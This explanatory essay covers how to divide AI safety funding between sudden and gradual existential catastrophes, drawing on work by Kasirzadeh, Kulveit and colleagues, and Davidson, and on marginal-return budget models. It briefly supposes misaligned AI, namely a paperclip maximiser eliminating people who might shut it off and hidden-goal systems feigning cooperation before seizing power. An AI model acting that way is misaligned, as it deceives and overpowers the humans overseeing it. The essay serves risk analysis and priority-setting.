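# How to divide AI safety effort when catastrophe could be sudden or gradual

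## What is being divided, and between which dangers?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Its gravest concern is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. For most of the field's history, people who worried about such a catastrophe pictured an abrupt event in which AI systems with their own goals overpower humanity before anyone can respond. In recent years, people have also worried that AI might gradually weaken institutions, livelihoods and human influence until nobody can repair the damage.

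The two dangers call for largely different work, and whoever pays for it has to choose. A foundation with $50 million to spend on AI safety next year can hire computer scientists to search AI models for hidden goals and test whether the models could escape their operators' control. It can also hire economists and political scientists to measure how much say people still have over firms and governments, and to design rules that preserve it. Whatever the foundation spends on one team it can't spend on the other, and its staff don't know which catastrophe is coming, if either is. Governments face the same problem when they assign regulators, as do researchers when they choose a career.

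### A single event or an accumulation

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, drew the distinction in the form that later writers have taken up. On her decisive hypothesis, the existential risk from artificial superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) comes from "abrupt large-scale events" that either lead to humanity's extinction or "cause an unrecoverable decline in its potential". On her accumulative hypothesis, it comes from "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions over time", which together weaken the whole system's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

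Kasirzadeh argues against the habit of treating decisive catastrophes as the only kind, and her main example is the philosopher Toby Ord. She quotes him as taking a catastrophe to be a "single decisive event rather than any combination of events that is bad in sum". Ord fits this view less neatly than the quotation suggests. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a survey of definitions, collects passages in which he dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the damage arrives much later, and counts a permanent freeze at today's level of civilisation as an existential catastrophe. For Ord, then, the decisive moment can pass unnoticed. But Kasirzadeh's criticism of the wider discussion of AI does not depend on him, and her sense of "decisive", which includes abruptness, is the useful one for sorting work.

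Kasirzadeh's example of the decisive path is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It acquires computers because more computing power would help, and it gets rid of people because they might switch it off. Each gain makes the next one easier, and in her analysis nothing in the surrounding economy resists strongly enough to stop it.

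Her scenario for the accumulative path, which she calls the perfect storm, takes place in 2040. By then automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fabricated video and text have made public argument almost impossible, surveillance has spread through both democracies and dictatorships, and networked household appliances have given criminals a way into almost everything. Society still functions, though badly, until an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. Unstable markets crash, people who no longer trust any news source riot, governments busy with their own emergencies fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

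The last weeks of that story would look much like a sudden catastrophe, but it counts as accumulative because a society with working institutions and some trust left might well have survived the same cyberattack. A funder can roughly distinguish the two kinds of risk by asking what would have averted the disaster. The risk was decisive if stopping one system or plot would have been enough, and accumulative if stopping the attack would only have left a brittle society vulnerable to the next one.

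Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing how quickly COVID-19 turned from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The example shows that shocks now spread worldwide, but economies and supply chains largely recovered from the pandemic, and her hypothesis requires a collapse from which they would not recover.

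### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of slow danger. It argues in six steps that humans could lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture simply because AI takes over the jobs that gave them that influence.

1. Economies, states and cultures at present give people broadly what they want, although nothing in their nature guarantees it.
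2. Two forces keep them that way. People steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems also cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both forces weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did, and so widen the gap.
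5. The systems influence one another, so trouble spreads. A company with economic power can buy favourable policy, which brings it more economic power.
6. If several systems drift together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of it, so an economy that ignored people would have had neither workers nor customers. States have also needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. The nearest thing to evidence about a state that needs people less comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and which Kulveit and colleagues cite as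 governments that have grown more independent of their citizens. The comparison suggests how a state would change if it needed people less, but gives little indication of how far, since even an oil state still has to staff its police and army with people.

In this account, the loss can happen without a plot or a breakdown, even if each AI system does what its user asks, because firms and states that keep people in charge fall behind rivals that do not. Whether AI that reliably did what people wanted would remove the danger is disputed. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, in which people may even grow richer through shareholdings or state payments while their part in economic decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the harsher outcome, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to obtain land, energy and other necessities because AI-run activity outbids them,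 even though the economy looks wealthy by the usual measures.

Kasirzadeh describes a society that grows fragile and then collapses after a shock it could once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that may run very smoothly, with growth, low crime and efficient public services, but in which humans no longer decide anything important. Making infrastructure and markets more robust would reduce the first danger but do little about the second. It might even entrench the second, because Kulveit and colleagues fear a stable economy that doesn't need people. Their scenario counts as "accumulative risk" only if the term covers any catastrophe that builds up from many smaller harms or shifts of power, with or without a final collapse. In that broad sense, gradual disempowerment and the perfect storm are both forms of accumulative risk.

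The word "alignment" also causes confusion. It usually means making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues use it for how well any system, including an economy or a government, satisfies what humans want, individually or collectively. A model can therefore be aligned in the usual sense while helping to make an economy misaligned in this broader sense.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes matters worse, and that both show a society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. On this view, strikes, bans, political movements and dislike of AI would change society's course long before disaster. The objection is slightly overstated, since Kasirzadeh allows for local recoveries along the way, and Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether humans would notice and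 resist. They answer that economic pressure would also capture the politics and culture through which people resist. Still, neither paper estimates how strong the resistance would be, and an estimate of accumulative risk that omits it will probably be too high.

Another doubt is about how bad the outcome would be. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile for people choosing careers, lists among the arguments against working on the problem that a future in which humans have lost control might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives. Few people would say the same of extinction caused by a paperclip-making AI. Comparing the two risks therefore means comparing how bad each outcome would be as well as how likely it is.

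### The path to catastrophe and the speed of AI progress

Kasirzadeh distinguishes sudden from gradual catastrophe by how each is caused, so it is a mistake to pair sudden catastrophe with fast AI progress and gradual catastrophe with slow progress. Her chart of the distinction has a time axis without units, which she calls purely illustrative. Vredenburgh, in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, likewise uses the distinction to separate the causal mechanisms that could bring about an existential threat.

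Fast progress can lead to an accumulative catastrophe. The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, expects humanity to cede control of the Earth gradually after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the range of human abilities). In his scenario, industries automate until they can sustain an economy without people, and pollution, resource depletion or armed conflict then kills everyone. He gives this scenario a 50% probability and places four-fifths of that between 2030 and 2040, with the last survivors dying in the decade after. The whole process would take less than a working lifetime, but no single event would cause the catastrophe.

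Conversely, slow progress can end in a decisive catastrophe. Paul Christiano, whom they also quote, thinks a sudden loss of control is unlikely at the outset. He describes a slow build-up in which training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence. These come to dominate the systems that contain them, and the result can be "sudden breakdowns". His case is borderline, because the long preparation matters as much as the end. For a clearer case, suppose AI improves by small steps over forty years, and systems with hidden goals cooperate the whole time because an early rebellion would fail. Eventually they operate enough of the army and the power supply to win, and they take over in a weekend. This catastrophe is still decisive, because catching the plot at any point would have prevented it.

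Rapid progress would shorten the time available for both kinds of work, so a forecast of it is not in itself a reason to put the money into work on decisive risk.

### Three kinds of work

We can classify projects by the same test of what would have averted the disaster. Decisive-risk work prevents abrupt catastrophes, accumulative-risk work prevents gradual ones, and shared work does some of both.

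| Kind of work | Examples |
|---|---|
| Decisive-risk work | Tests of whether a model can act autonomously or has other dangerous abilities; methods that keep AI systems honest with their operators; international monitoring of the most advanced AI projects, with an agreed emergency response |
| Accumulative-risk work | Statistics on the share of output and of major corporate decisions that AI accounts for; laws that require human oversight of critical decisions; regulators in separate sectors who pool data on how AI-related harms add up |
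| Shared work | Research into how AI models work internally; protection of power grids against AI-driven attack; better means for states to agree on limits to AI and to check compliance |

Kulveit and colleagues describe honesty research and tests for dangerous abilities as work motivated by abrupt scenarios, and they propose the statistics and the oversight laws as remedies for gradual ones. The two sorts of monitoring come from Kasirzadeh. For decisive risk she wants centralised control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and for accumulative risk a network of bodies that watch their own sectors, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system.

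Leading AI companies already do a lot of work in the first row. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and observes that the companies' usual model assessments focus on the sudden kind, along with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. One practical reason is that an evaluator can test whether a single model will help design a pathogen, but cannot learn from examining that model what ten thousand firms will do with it. For harm that arises from interactions, Chin recommends other tools, such as maps of how AI agents deal with one another and Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a safety engineering method that looks for unsafe interactions in a system whose parts may all be working properly.

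The shared row needs some defence, because a project can easily be labelled shared to appeal to two donors. Kasirzadeh's example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers first wanted interpretable models to address social harms such as unfair decisions, and that work grew into methods now applied to existential risk. A tool that exposes a model's hidden goal could also help an official understand a system that a ministry has come to rely on. Power grids belong in the row because the perfect storm begins with an attack on them, and Kasirzadeh's runaway superintelligence wins partly by controlling energy supplies. Agreements between states belong there because central oversight of advanced AI needs them, and because Kulveit and colleagues expect a country's limits on AI's role in the economy to fail if its competitors ignore such limits.

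Power concentration, in which a small group of humans gains lasting control over everyone else, has no row of its own because it could happen suddenly, through an AI-assisted coup, or gradually, through the capture of markets and political parties. A project against it is therefore classified by which of these it aims to prevent.

### Credence, expected value and the next dollar

Most reasoning about how to split a budget relies on three ideas from decision theory and economics. One is credence, the probability a person assigns to a claim. Someone with a 10% credence in a decisive catastrophe this century thinks it is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check such credences against, and careful people's credences differ widely.

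Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes' values, weighted by their probabilities. It lets a funder compare a long shot with a safe bet. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide many donors and career-changers use, scores a 10% chance of solving an entire problem the same as a certainty of solving a tenth of it. The guide treats this rule as a good approximation, though it acknowledges that a cautious person might value the two differently. For an existential risk, solving a tenth of the problem means removing a tenth of the probability, for instance lowering it from 10% to 9%.

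The marginal return is the good that the next unit of money or labour does, which can differ widely from the average return. Mass immunisation of children is extremely effective, but governments and the Gates Foundation already pursue it vigorously, so 80,000 Hours concludes that a new donor is less likely to find a top opportunity there. Similarly, another million dollars might add little to a branch of AI safety whose work has been valuable so far.

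Since marginal returns are hard to estimate directly, the framework breaks them into three ratios. 80,000 Hours developed it from an earlier version by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. The essay *against neglectedness*, which argues that the framework gives its third factor too much weight, sets them out like this:

- Scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
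- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In words, scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort the problem already receives. 80,000 Hours calls the second factor solvability. When the three are multiplied, "% of the problem solved" stands once below the line and once above it, so it cancels, and "% increase in resources" cancels in the same way:

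(good done ÷ % solved) × (% solved ÷ % more resources) × (% more resources ÷ extra dollar) = good done ÷ extra dollar

In an invented example, solving a problem completely is worth 1,000 units of good, or 10 units for each percentage point solved. Doubling the effort solves 10% of the problem, or 0.1 percentage points for each 1% of extra effort. The world spends $100 million a year on the problem, so another $1 million is a 1% increase and does 10 × 0.1 × 1 = 1 unit of good. If the world were spending only $10 million, the extra million would be a 10% increase and would do 10 units of good.

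Readers' comments under the essay *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* restate the formula with calculus. If u(R) is the good that R dollars achieve and U is the good of a complete solution, then scale is U, neglectedness is 1/R, and tractability is R × u′(R)/U, where u′(R) is the slope of u at R. Their product is u′(R), the marginal return. The three factors therefore add no information, and they help only because people find them easier to guess than the marginal return.

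The essay assumes logarithmic returns, so each doubling of resources solves about the same share of the problem. Tractability then stays constant as spending grows, and marginal returns decline only because the problem becomes less neglected. If one doubling solves 10% of a typical problem, it would completely solve a problem ten times as tractable, while a problem a tenth as tractable would need about a thousand times the resources to be 10% solved. Few problems that people seriously consider lie outside those limits, which explains the factor of 100 in the title. The essay makes an exception for problems that nobody knows how to attack. Gradual disempowerment may be one, since Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Early spending can also have little effect. One commenter points out that a second million dollars for a COVID-19 vaccine would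 have achieved almost nothing, while a second hundred billion would have achieved a great deal.

Credences enter the formula through scale, because the good of removing a risk is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause. Someone who thinks decisive catastrophe is ten times as likely as accumulative catastrophe, and equally bad, gives it ten times the scale. If work on decisive risk also receives ten times the money, the two differences cancel, and the next dollar does equal good on either risk if both are equally tractable.

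80,000 Hours warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that scale and neglectedness must refer to the same problem. The two are easily mismatched for accumulative risk. Gradual disempowerment looks very neglected because few people work on it by name, but courts, newspapers, trade unions and competition authorities all defend human influence in some way, at enormous expense. 80,000 Hours recommends counting only deliberate effort under neglectedness and then lowering tractability, because others will already have tried many of the promising approaches. A funder who counts only deliberate effort but does not lower tractability will overrate the work.

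The formula also needs correcting for work that reduces both risks, because it considers one problem at a time. The returns against each risk have to be added together. Suppose grid protection yields 0.6 units per million dollars against decisive risk and another 0.6 against accumulative risk. Its total of 1.2 makes it a better purchase than a specialised project that yields 1 against a single risk, even though grid protection yields less against either risk alone.

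## How would expected value divide a fixed budget?

Suppose one planner controls the $100 million a year that the world spends on decisive and accumulative risks, and wants to remove as much expected harm as possible. To keep the arithmetic simple, the planner ignores work that addresses both risks, so every dollar goes to one or the other. Returns diminish in both areas because people fund the most promising projects first.

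The planner can start from any split and ask what one more million would do on each side. If it would do 5 units of good against accumulative risk, and the last million spent on decisive risk did only 3, moving a million across gains about 2 units. The move also narrows the gap, since the area that gains money uses up its best remaining projects and the area that loses money drops its weakest. The planner keeps going until the gap closes, so at the best split the marginal return is the same in both areas. Write D and A for the amounts spent on decisive and accumulative risk, and f(D) and g(A) for the good those amounts do. The condition is then

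f′(D) = g′(A), with D + A = 100

where the dash marks the slope, as before. There is one exception. If an area's very first dollar would do less good than the other area's last, it gets nothing.

At least one large funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses this rule for part of its giving. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how its staff choose among causes in global health. They convert gains in health and income into a single unit, compare what another dollar would do in each cause, and move money towards the better one. In Oehlsen's hypothetical example, a grantmaker chooses between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa, which killed about 387,000 people under 20 in 2019, and childhood cancer in the United States. Tumours killed about 7,420 people under 20 that year in all high-income countries together. Preventive malaria medicine costs only $5 to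 $6.50 per child per year. The grantmaker therefore funds malaria work first, and turns to cancer only when another dollar would save no more children from malaria than from cancer. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point. The account leaves out the funder's grants against global catastrophic risks, where the comparison is harder because nobody can count averted catastrophes the way health workers count deaths.

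### Shares in proportion to weights

To turn the rule into percentages, the planner needs a curve for how returns diminish. The usual choice is again a logarithmic curve, where each doubling adds the same gain. Oehlsen uses this curve for income, so a dollar given to someone who lives on $500 a year counts a hundred times as much as a dollar given to someone who lives on $50,000.

Each area also needs a weight: the probability of its catastrophe, times the stakes, times the tractability of the work. Call the weights d and a. The good done is d × ln D in one area and a × ln A in the other, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the marginal returns are d/D and a/A. Setting these equal gives

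d/D = a/A, and so D/A = d/a

Each area's share of the budget is therefore its share of the total weight.

If a decisive catastrophe has a 20% probability and an accumulative one has a 5% probability, and the two are equally bad and work on them is equally tractable, the weights are 20 and 5. The planner then spends $80 million on decisive risk and $20 million on accumulative risk. The marginal returns, 20/80 and 5/20, are both 0.25, which satisfies the rule. These probabilities are invented, and only their ratio affects the split.

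If accumulative-risk work is four times as tractable, its weight rises from 5 to 20 and the split becomes 50/50. If it is a quarter as tractable, its weight falls to 1.25 and the split is about 94/6. Stakes change the weight in the same way. A planner who thinks an accumulative catastrophe would be half as bad as a decisive one halves its weight and gets a split of about 89/11.

Moderate mistakes in the split waste less of the budget's value than one might expect, because marginal returns are almost equal near the best split. With weights of 20 and 5, even a 50/50 split does as much good as $82 million divided correctly.

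The logarithmic curve is unrealistically steep at zero. Its slope there is infinite, so any area with any weight gets some money. In reality, no area starts at zero, because courts, unions and newspapers do some of the work anyway. If their efforts already achieve as much against accumulative risk as $10 million of deliberate work would, the best split in the example shifts from 80/20 to 88/12. If they achieve as much as $25 million would, accumulative-risk work gets nothing.

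Data on drug approvals, industrial experience and the history of research roughly fit this logarithmic curve, according to Cotton-Barratt (2015) in *The law of logarithmic returns*. There is also a theoretical argument for it. Suppose a field has many unrelated problems, and about as many take one to ten years of work as take ten to a hundred. If hard problems are on average no more valuable than easy ones, solving the second group brings the same benefit as solving the first for about ten times the work. Each equal gain therefore requires multiplying total effort by about the same factor, so returns are roughly logarithmic.

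The argument holds even if researchers are bad at picking problems. Cotton-Barratt compares ideal choices with complete ignorance, in which people work on every problem at once, and finds roughly logarithmic returns in both cases. Returns diminish a little more slowly under ignorance. In a spreadsheet model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, raising effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of 1.4, while logarithmic returns would have cut it by a factor of 2. With 200 problems, the factor was 1.9.

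Cotton-Barratt also says the approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and in fields where one discovery is worth far more than the next best. Both conditions may apply here. Deliberate work against accumulative risk has barely begun, and a reliable way of keeping very capable AI honest could be worth more than everything else in decisive-risk research. The second condition is less serious than it looks, though. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected return on working on a single problem of unknown difficulty is often close to logarithmic, even though the actual benefit arrives all at once.

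### When returns diminish faster or slower

A more general model lets the planner choose how quickly returns diminish. Economists call the curve isoelastic: each 1% of extra spending lowers the marginal return by about η%, and η (the Greek letter eta) stays the same at every level of spending. The marginal returns are now d/D^η and a/A^η, and setting them equal gives

D/A = (d/a)^(1/η)

The logarithmic curve is the case η = 1. At η = 2, returns diminish faster, and doubling an area's money cuts its marginal return to a quarter. At η = 0.5, doubling the money only cuts the marginal return to about 71% of its previous value. The example's 4:1 weights give a 2:1 split of the budget at η = 2 and a 16:1 split at η = 0.5. The table lists the decisive share first.

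| Tractability of accumulative-risk work, relative to decisive-risk work | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as tractable | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Equally tractable | 67/33 | 80/20 | 94/6 |
| A quarter as tractable | 80/20 | 94/6 | 99.6/0.4 |

As η approaches zero, nearly the whole budget goes to the area with the larger weight. As η grows, the split approaches 50/50 whatever the weights. In the outer columns, where η is not 1, an area's tractability changes as it receives more money, so "equally tractable" has to mean equally tractable at the same level of spending.

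The range of available projects determines η, as *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* explains. If a funder starts accepting projects half as cost-effective as its previous minimum, and this doubles the amount of money it can place, returns are logarithmic. If the amount quadruples, η is 0.5, and if it grows by only about 41%, η is 2. The essay's author says they have no idea which distribution is realistic.

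Those who do guess tend to guess that returns diminish slowly. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* treats the logarithmic curve as fairly conservative for altruistic projects. A donor with years to think will find better uses for a second million, even if it initially looks much less useful than the first. *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas?* (Dickens, 2016) concludes that even a very large foundation should concentrate on a few causes, since returns in the most promising ones are unlikely to diminish fast enough to justify spreading out. In the model, these views imply a lower η and a more lopsided split than 80/20.

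These arguments are more persuasive for a ten-year plan than for next year's budget. A field with a few dozen specialists can't absorb ten times its present funding in twelve months, because the people it would hire haven't trained yet. A planner could reasonably use a high η for the coming year and a lower one for the decade.

### New money and old money

So far the planner has divided the whole budget from scratch. Real funders decide after other people have already spent money, and this can completely change the best way to divide their own budgets.

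Suppose the field spends 100 units, split 95/5 instead of the 80/20 that the weights call for, and someone then adds 10 units. The best split of 110 units is 88/22. Decisive-risk work already has more than 88, so all 10 new units go to accumulative-risk work, which brings the totals to 95/15. Before the addition, the marginal return was 20/95, or about 0.21, for decisive-risk work and 5/5, or 1, for accumulative-risk work. Afterward, the return for accumulative-risk work is 5/15, or about 0.33, which is still higher than 0.21. New money should be split 80/20 only once accumulative-risk work reaches 23.75 units, a quarter of 95.

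Two people can therefore agree that the field should spend 80% of its money on decisive risk and that none of the next 10 units should go there. They will seem to disagree if one is talking about the total and the other about new money.

The result is sensitive to the shape of the returns curve. At η = 0.5 the ideal ratio is 16:1, and a field split 95/5 is already close to it. The best split of 110 units is about 103.5/6.5, so decisive-risk work gets 8.5 of the 10 new units and accumulative-risk work gets 1.5. Logarithmic returns give the same split if accumulative-risk work is only a quarter as tractable.

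The best way to divide a gift also depends on its size. Suppose a foundation with $50 million enters a field in which others already spend $95 million and $5 million. With logarithmic returns and weights of 20 and 5, the best split of the combined $150 million is 120/30, so the foundation should give $25 million to each side. It splits its own budget evenly even though it believes the field's should be split 80/20. This would also multiply spending on accumulative risk by six in one year. Oehlsen observes that returns diminish especially for money from a single source, so the foundation might do better to spread the increase over several years.

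### Why this is different from spreading financial risk

Dividing a budget between two dangers resembles spreading an investment across many different shares, but the reasons differ. An investor holds shares that rise and fall at different times to make the overall result steadier. A second million adds less to a person's comfort than the first, so a steady gain is worth more to the investor than a gamble with the same average.

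A planner who maximises expected value has no such preference. In the running example, there is an 80% chance that no decisive catastrophe is on its way, in which case most of the $80 million will prevent nothing. The planner accepts this, just as a town accepts that it may never need its flood wall. The planner keeps the other $20 million out of decisive-risk work because the projects it would fund there aren't good enough.

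Suppose returns did not diminish, so that every million dollars spent on decisive risk did 4 units of good and every million spent on accumulative risk did 1 unit, no matter how much others had already spent. The planner would then put all $100 million into decisive-risk work, however uncertain it was which catastrophe lay ahead. By contrast, an investor who could buy a risky share with an average return of 4% and a safe one with a return of 1% would often buy some of each.

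The investor also has to know whether the two shares tend to fall together, but the planner can ignore whether the two risks are correlated as long as the benefit of working on one doesn't depend on what happens with the other.

Some philosophers, of whom Lara Buchak is the best known, think that a rational person may be cautious in a stronger sense, by giving the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities warrant. On that view, hedging can make sense even when returns are constant. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, replies that people may take this attitude towards their own lives, but should maximise expected welfare when acting for others. The reply is attractive here because an existential catastrophe would almost entirely harm people other than the donor. Snowden had earlier allowed one practical exception in *Does risk aversion give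 an agent with purely altruistic preferences* (2015), which grants that a donor might reasonably play safe in the short term to avoid losing the motivation to give later.

Complementary inputs are another reason to split money that doesn't depend on caution. Safety researchers and computers achieve little without each other, so their effects multiply rather than add. *When causes multiply* shows that spending on such inputs should be proportional to their output elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input grows by 1%. If a 1% rise in researchers adds 0.6% to output and a 1% rise in computing adds 0.3%, researchers should get twice as much money. This reasoning applies to two areas of AI safety only if progress in one makes work in the other more valuable.

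### What a small donor should do

In *Giving your all* (1997), the economist Steven Landsburg used marginal reasoning to argue that anyone who cares only about the recipients should give everything to one charity, a conclusion many charitable people dislike. His example is a donor who plans to give to CARE, an aid organisation, today and to the American Cancer Society tomorrow. If the donor heard that a stranger had just given to CARE, that wouldn't be a good reason to skip CARE and give to the Cancer Society instead, because CARE's needs would be almost as great as before. CARE's needs are also almost as great after the donor's own gift, so that gift can't be a reason to switch tomorrow.

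*The one charity theorem* gives the mathematics in a few lines. Let the total good U be a smooth function of the money each area receives, and let a donor add small amounts x to decisive-risk work and y to accumulative-risk work. Then

change in U ≈ (∂U/∂D) × x + (∂U/∂A) × y

The two slopes are the marginal returns. A small gift doesn't noticeably change them, so the donor does the most good by putting the whole gift where the slope is steeper, unless the slopes are exactly equal, which is very unlikely. Econlib (2008), an economics website, similarly argues that only a donor who is both extremely wealthy and extremely generous could give enough to turn the most important cause into the second most important.

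If the field spends $95 million on decisive risk and $5 million on accumulative risk, with the same weights as before, a donor who gives $10,000 to accumulative-risk work raises spending there by 0.2% and lowers its marginal return by about 0.2%. That return started at nearly five times the return on decisive-risk work, so the donor should give the whole $10,000 to accumulative-risk work. If the field were already close to an 80/20 split, the donor would lose almost nothing by choosing either area, and could sensibly pick the one whose charities they know best.

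This advice fails if a whole field follows it at once. Suppose 10,000 people with $10,000 each read the same figures on the same day and all give to accumulative-risk work. Spending there jumps from $5 million to $105 million, and its marginal return falls to less than a quarter of the return on decisive-risk work. If they give one after another, and each checks the current totals first, early donors choose accumulative-risk work and later donors choose one area or the other. The field ends up with $160 million for decisive risk and $40 million for accumulative risk, an 80/20 split, although every donor backed a single area. Small donors therefore need up-to-date information about what others give far more than they need to diversify.

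Snowden likewise concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions, not typical individuals. But whether a donor counts as large depends on what they are funding. Reducing Suffering's *When should altruists be financially risk averse* points out that the charity with the best use for its first dollar may no longer be the best choice after it has received $100,000. Half a million dollars is a small amount for the field of AI safety but a large one for a three-person institute, so a donor with that much might support several institutes in one area.

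### Work that needs a minimum scale

All of this assumes that the first dollars spent on each kind of work do the most good. Some work achieves nothing until it reaches a certain size, and in that case a balanced split can be the worst choice.

An international agreement to keep people in charge of important economic decisions may be worthless if only a few countries sign, because of competition from the rest. Suppose a campaign for such an agreement needs $30 million to succeed, anything less is wasted, and accumulative-risk work offers no other projects. Decisive-risk work still has logarithmic returns and a weight of 20, so moving $30 million of a $100 million budget from it to the campaign loses 20 × ln(100/70), or about 7 units of good. The planner should therefore fund the campaign in full if success would be worth more than 7 units, and otherwise give it nothing. The 80/20 split would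 lose about 4.5 units and gain nothing, because $20 million is too little for the campaign to succeed.

Following the equal-marginal-return rule won't lead a funder to the better answer here. The first million given to the campaign does no good by itself, so a funder who considers only the next million will leave everything in decisive-risk work, even if the agreement would be worth 50 units. The funder has to estimate the cost of the whole campaign and compare complete plans.

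Work on decisive catastrophes may have thresholds too. A monitoring scheme that misses one of the few companies able to build the most dangerous systems may protect nobody. If each area needed $60 million to achieve anything, a $100 million budget could pay for only one, and a small change in the planner's credences might move all the money to the other. If donors each have only a few million dollars, no gift is useful unless others give too. They can get around this by pledging money on the condition that the total reaches the required amount.

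A threshold is less of a problem when the planner is unsure where it lies. Suppose the planner thinks a campaign is equally likely to need $5–10 million, $10–20 million or $20–40 million, with the odds within each range spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Raising the budget from $5 million to $10 million then adds a third to the chance of success, and so does each of the next two doublings. Expected returns over that range are exactly logarithmic, even though the campaign will either succeed completely or fail. Research on a problem of unknown difficulty often has similar expected returns. A treaty that takes effect only after a fixed number of countries have ratified it is closer to the all-or-nothing case, and funders should treat it as a single large purchase.

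## How far do the two risks depend on each other?

Decisive and accumulative risk may not be separate problems, although the 80/20 split treats them as if money spent on one leaves the other unchanged. Badly aligned AI could cause both catastrophes, in which case alignment research reduces both risks. A society that has already lost much of its influence and resilience may also be easier for AI systems to overthrow. And humanity has to survive both dangers, so escaping one achieves little if the other is going to happen anyway.

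### Does gradual disempowerment need misaligned AI?

Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, thinks gradual disempowerment is mostly not a separate risk. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes on the paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, he argues that the convincing versions either rely on misaligned AI or leave a few humans in control of everyone else. He accepts that all humans could lose power even with aligned AI, but guesses that this is about ten times less likely than the other two outcomes. Kulveit and two co-authors, David Duvenaud and David Krueger, replied in the comments.

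Davidson grants that people will stop earning wages once AI does all the work, but they own the data centres, factories and shares. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners, who can have capable AI invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages, he expects competition to push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, because firms can quickly build more computers and run more AI workers. If AI wages stay higher than that, governments can tax away more than half and give the money to people. Davidson expects the owners of wealth to still be human, but he expects wealth to become severely concentrated because only a small fraction of people own much capital.

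Kulveit replies that ownership is less secure than it looks. Property rights and taxes work only because a state enforces them, so people who live on dividends and benefits depend on the state more than people who work. Duvenaud adds that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. He also points out that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their financial advice. On balance, that example supports Davidson because, as another commenter observed, the same rules shut out AI systems, so the gains go to the humans who are allowed to invest.

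Owning something is also different from controlling it. Kulveit's example is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, Britain's tax authority, which descends from bodies that began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Early kings had a large say in how customs were collected and could spend the proceeds, but today's king has almost no say in either. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, who owned the land and had political connections but missed out on most of the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. A commenter under Davidson's post points out a weakness in the royal example. Charles I was executed and James II lost his throne when they tried to overrule Parliament, and later kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused. That history looks more like a violent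 takeover followed by surrender than a slow drift.

Davidson argues that consumers will still steer culture, because people with money will decide what succeeds even if AI produces most of what people read and watch. Some will fall for content that exploits their weaknesses, as happens now on TikTok, but he expects them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit objects that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them, so whoever produces most of the culture also shapes what consumers want. He cites people in India and Pakistan with almost no economic power whose anonymous accounts influence right-wing debate on American social media. Davidson answers that humans will own the AI that makes the culture. Duvenaud doubts that this will help much, because people already produce clickbait for money, and the owners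 may be shareholders in a company that competes to make the most clickable content.

The share of culture that AI makes may matter less than this exchange suggests. One commenter imagines that groups that favour human control fund 1% of the AI systems that produce content, and groups that favour AI control fund the other 99%. If 1% is enough to make content about as engaging as it can be, the two sides compete on nearly equal terms, and the side whose message people prefer wins.

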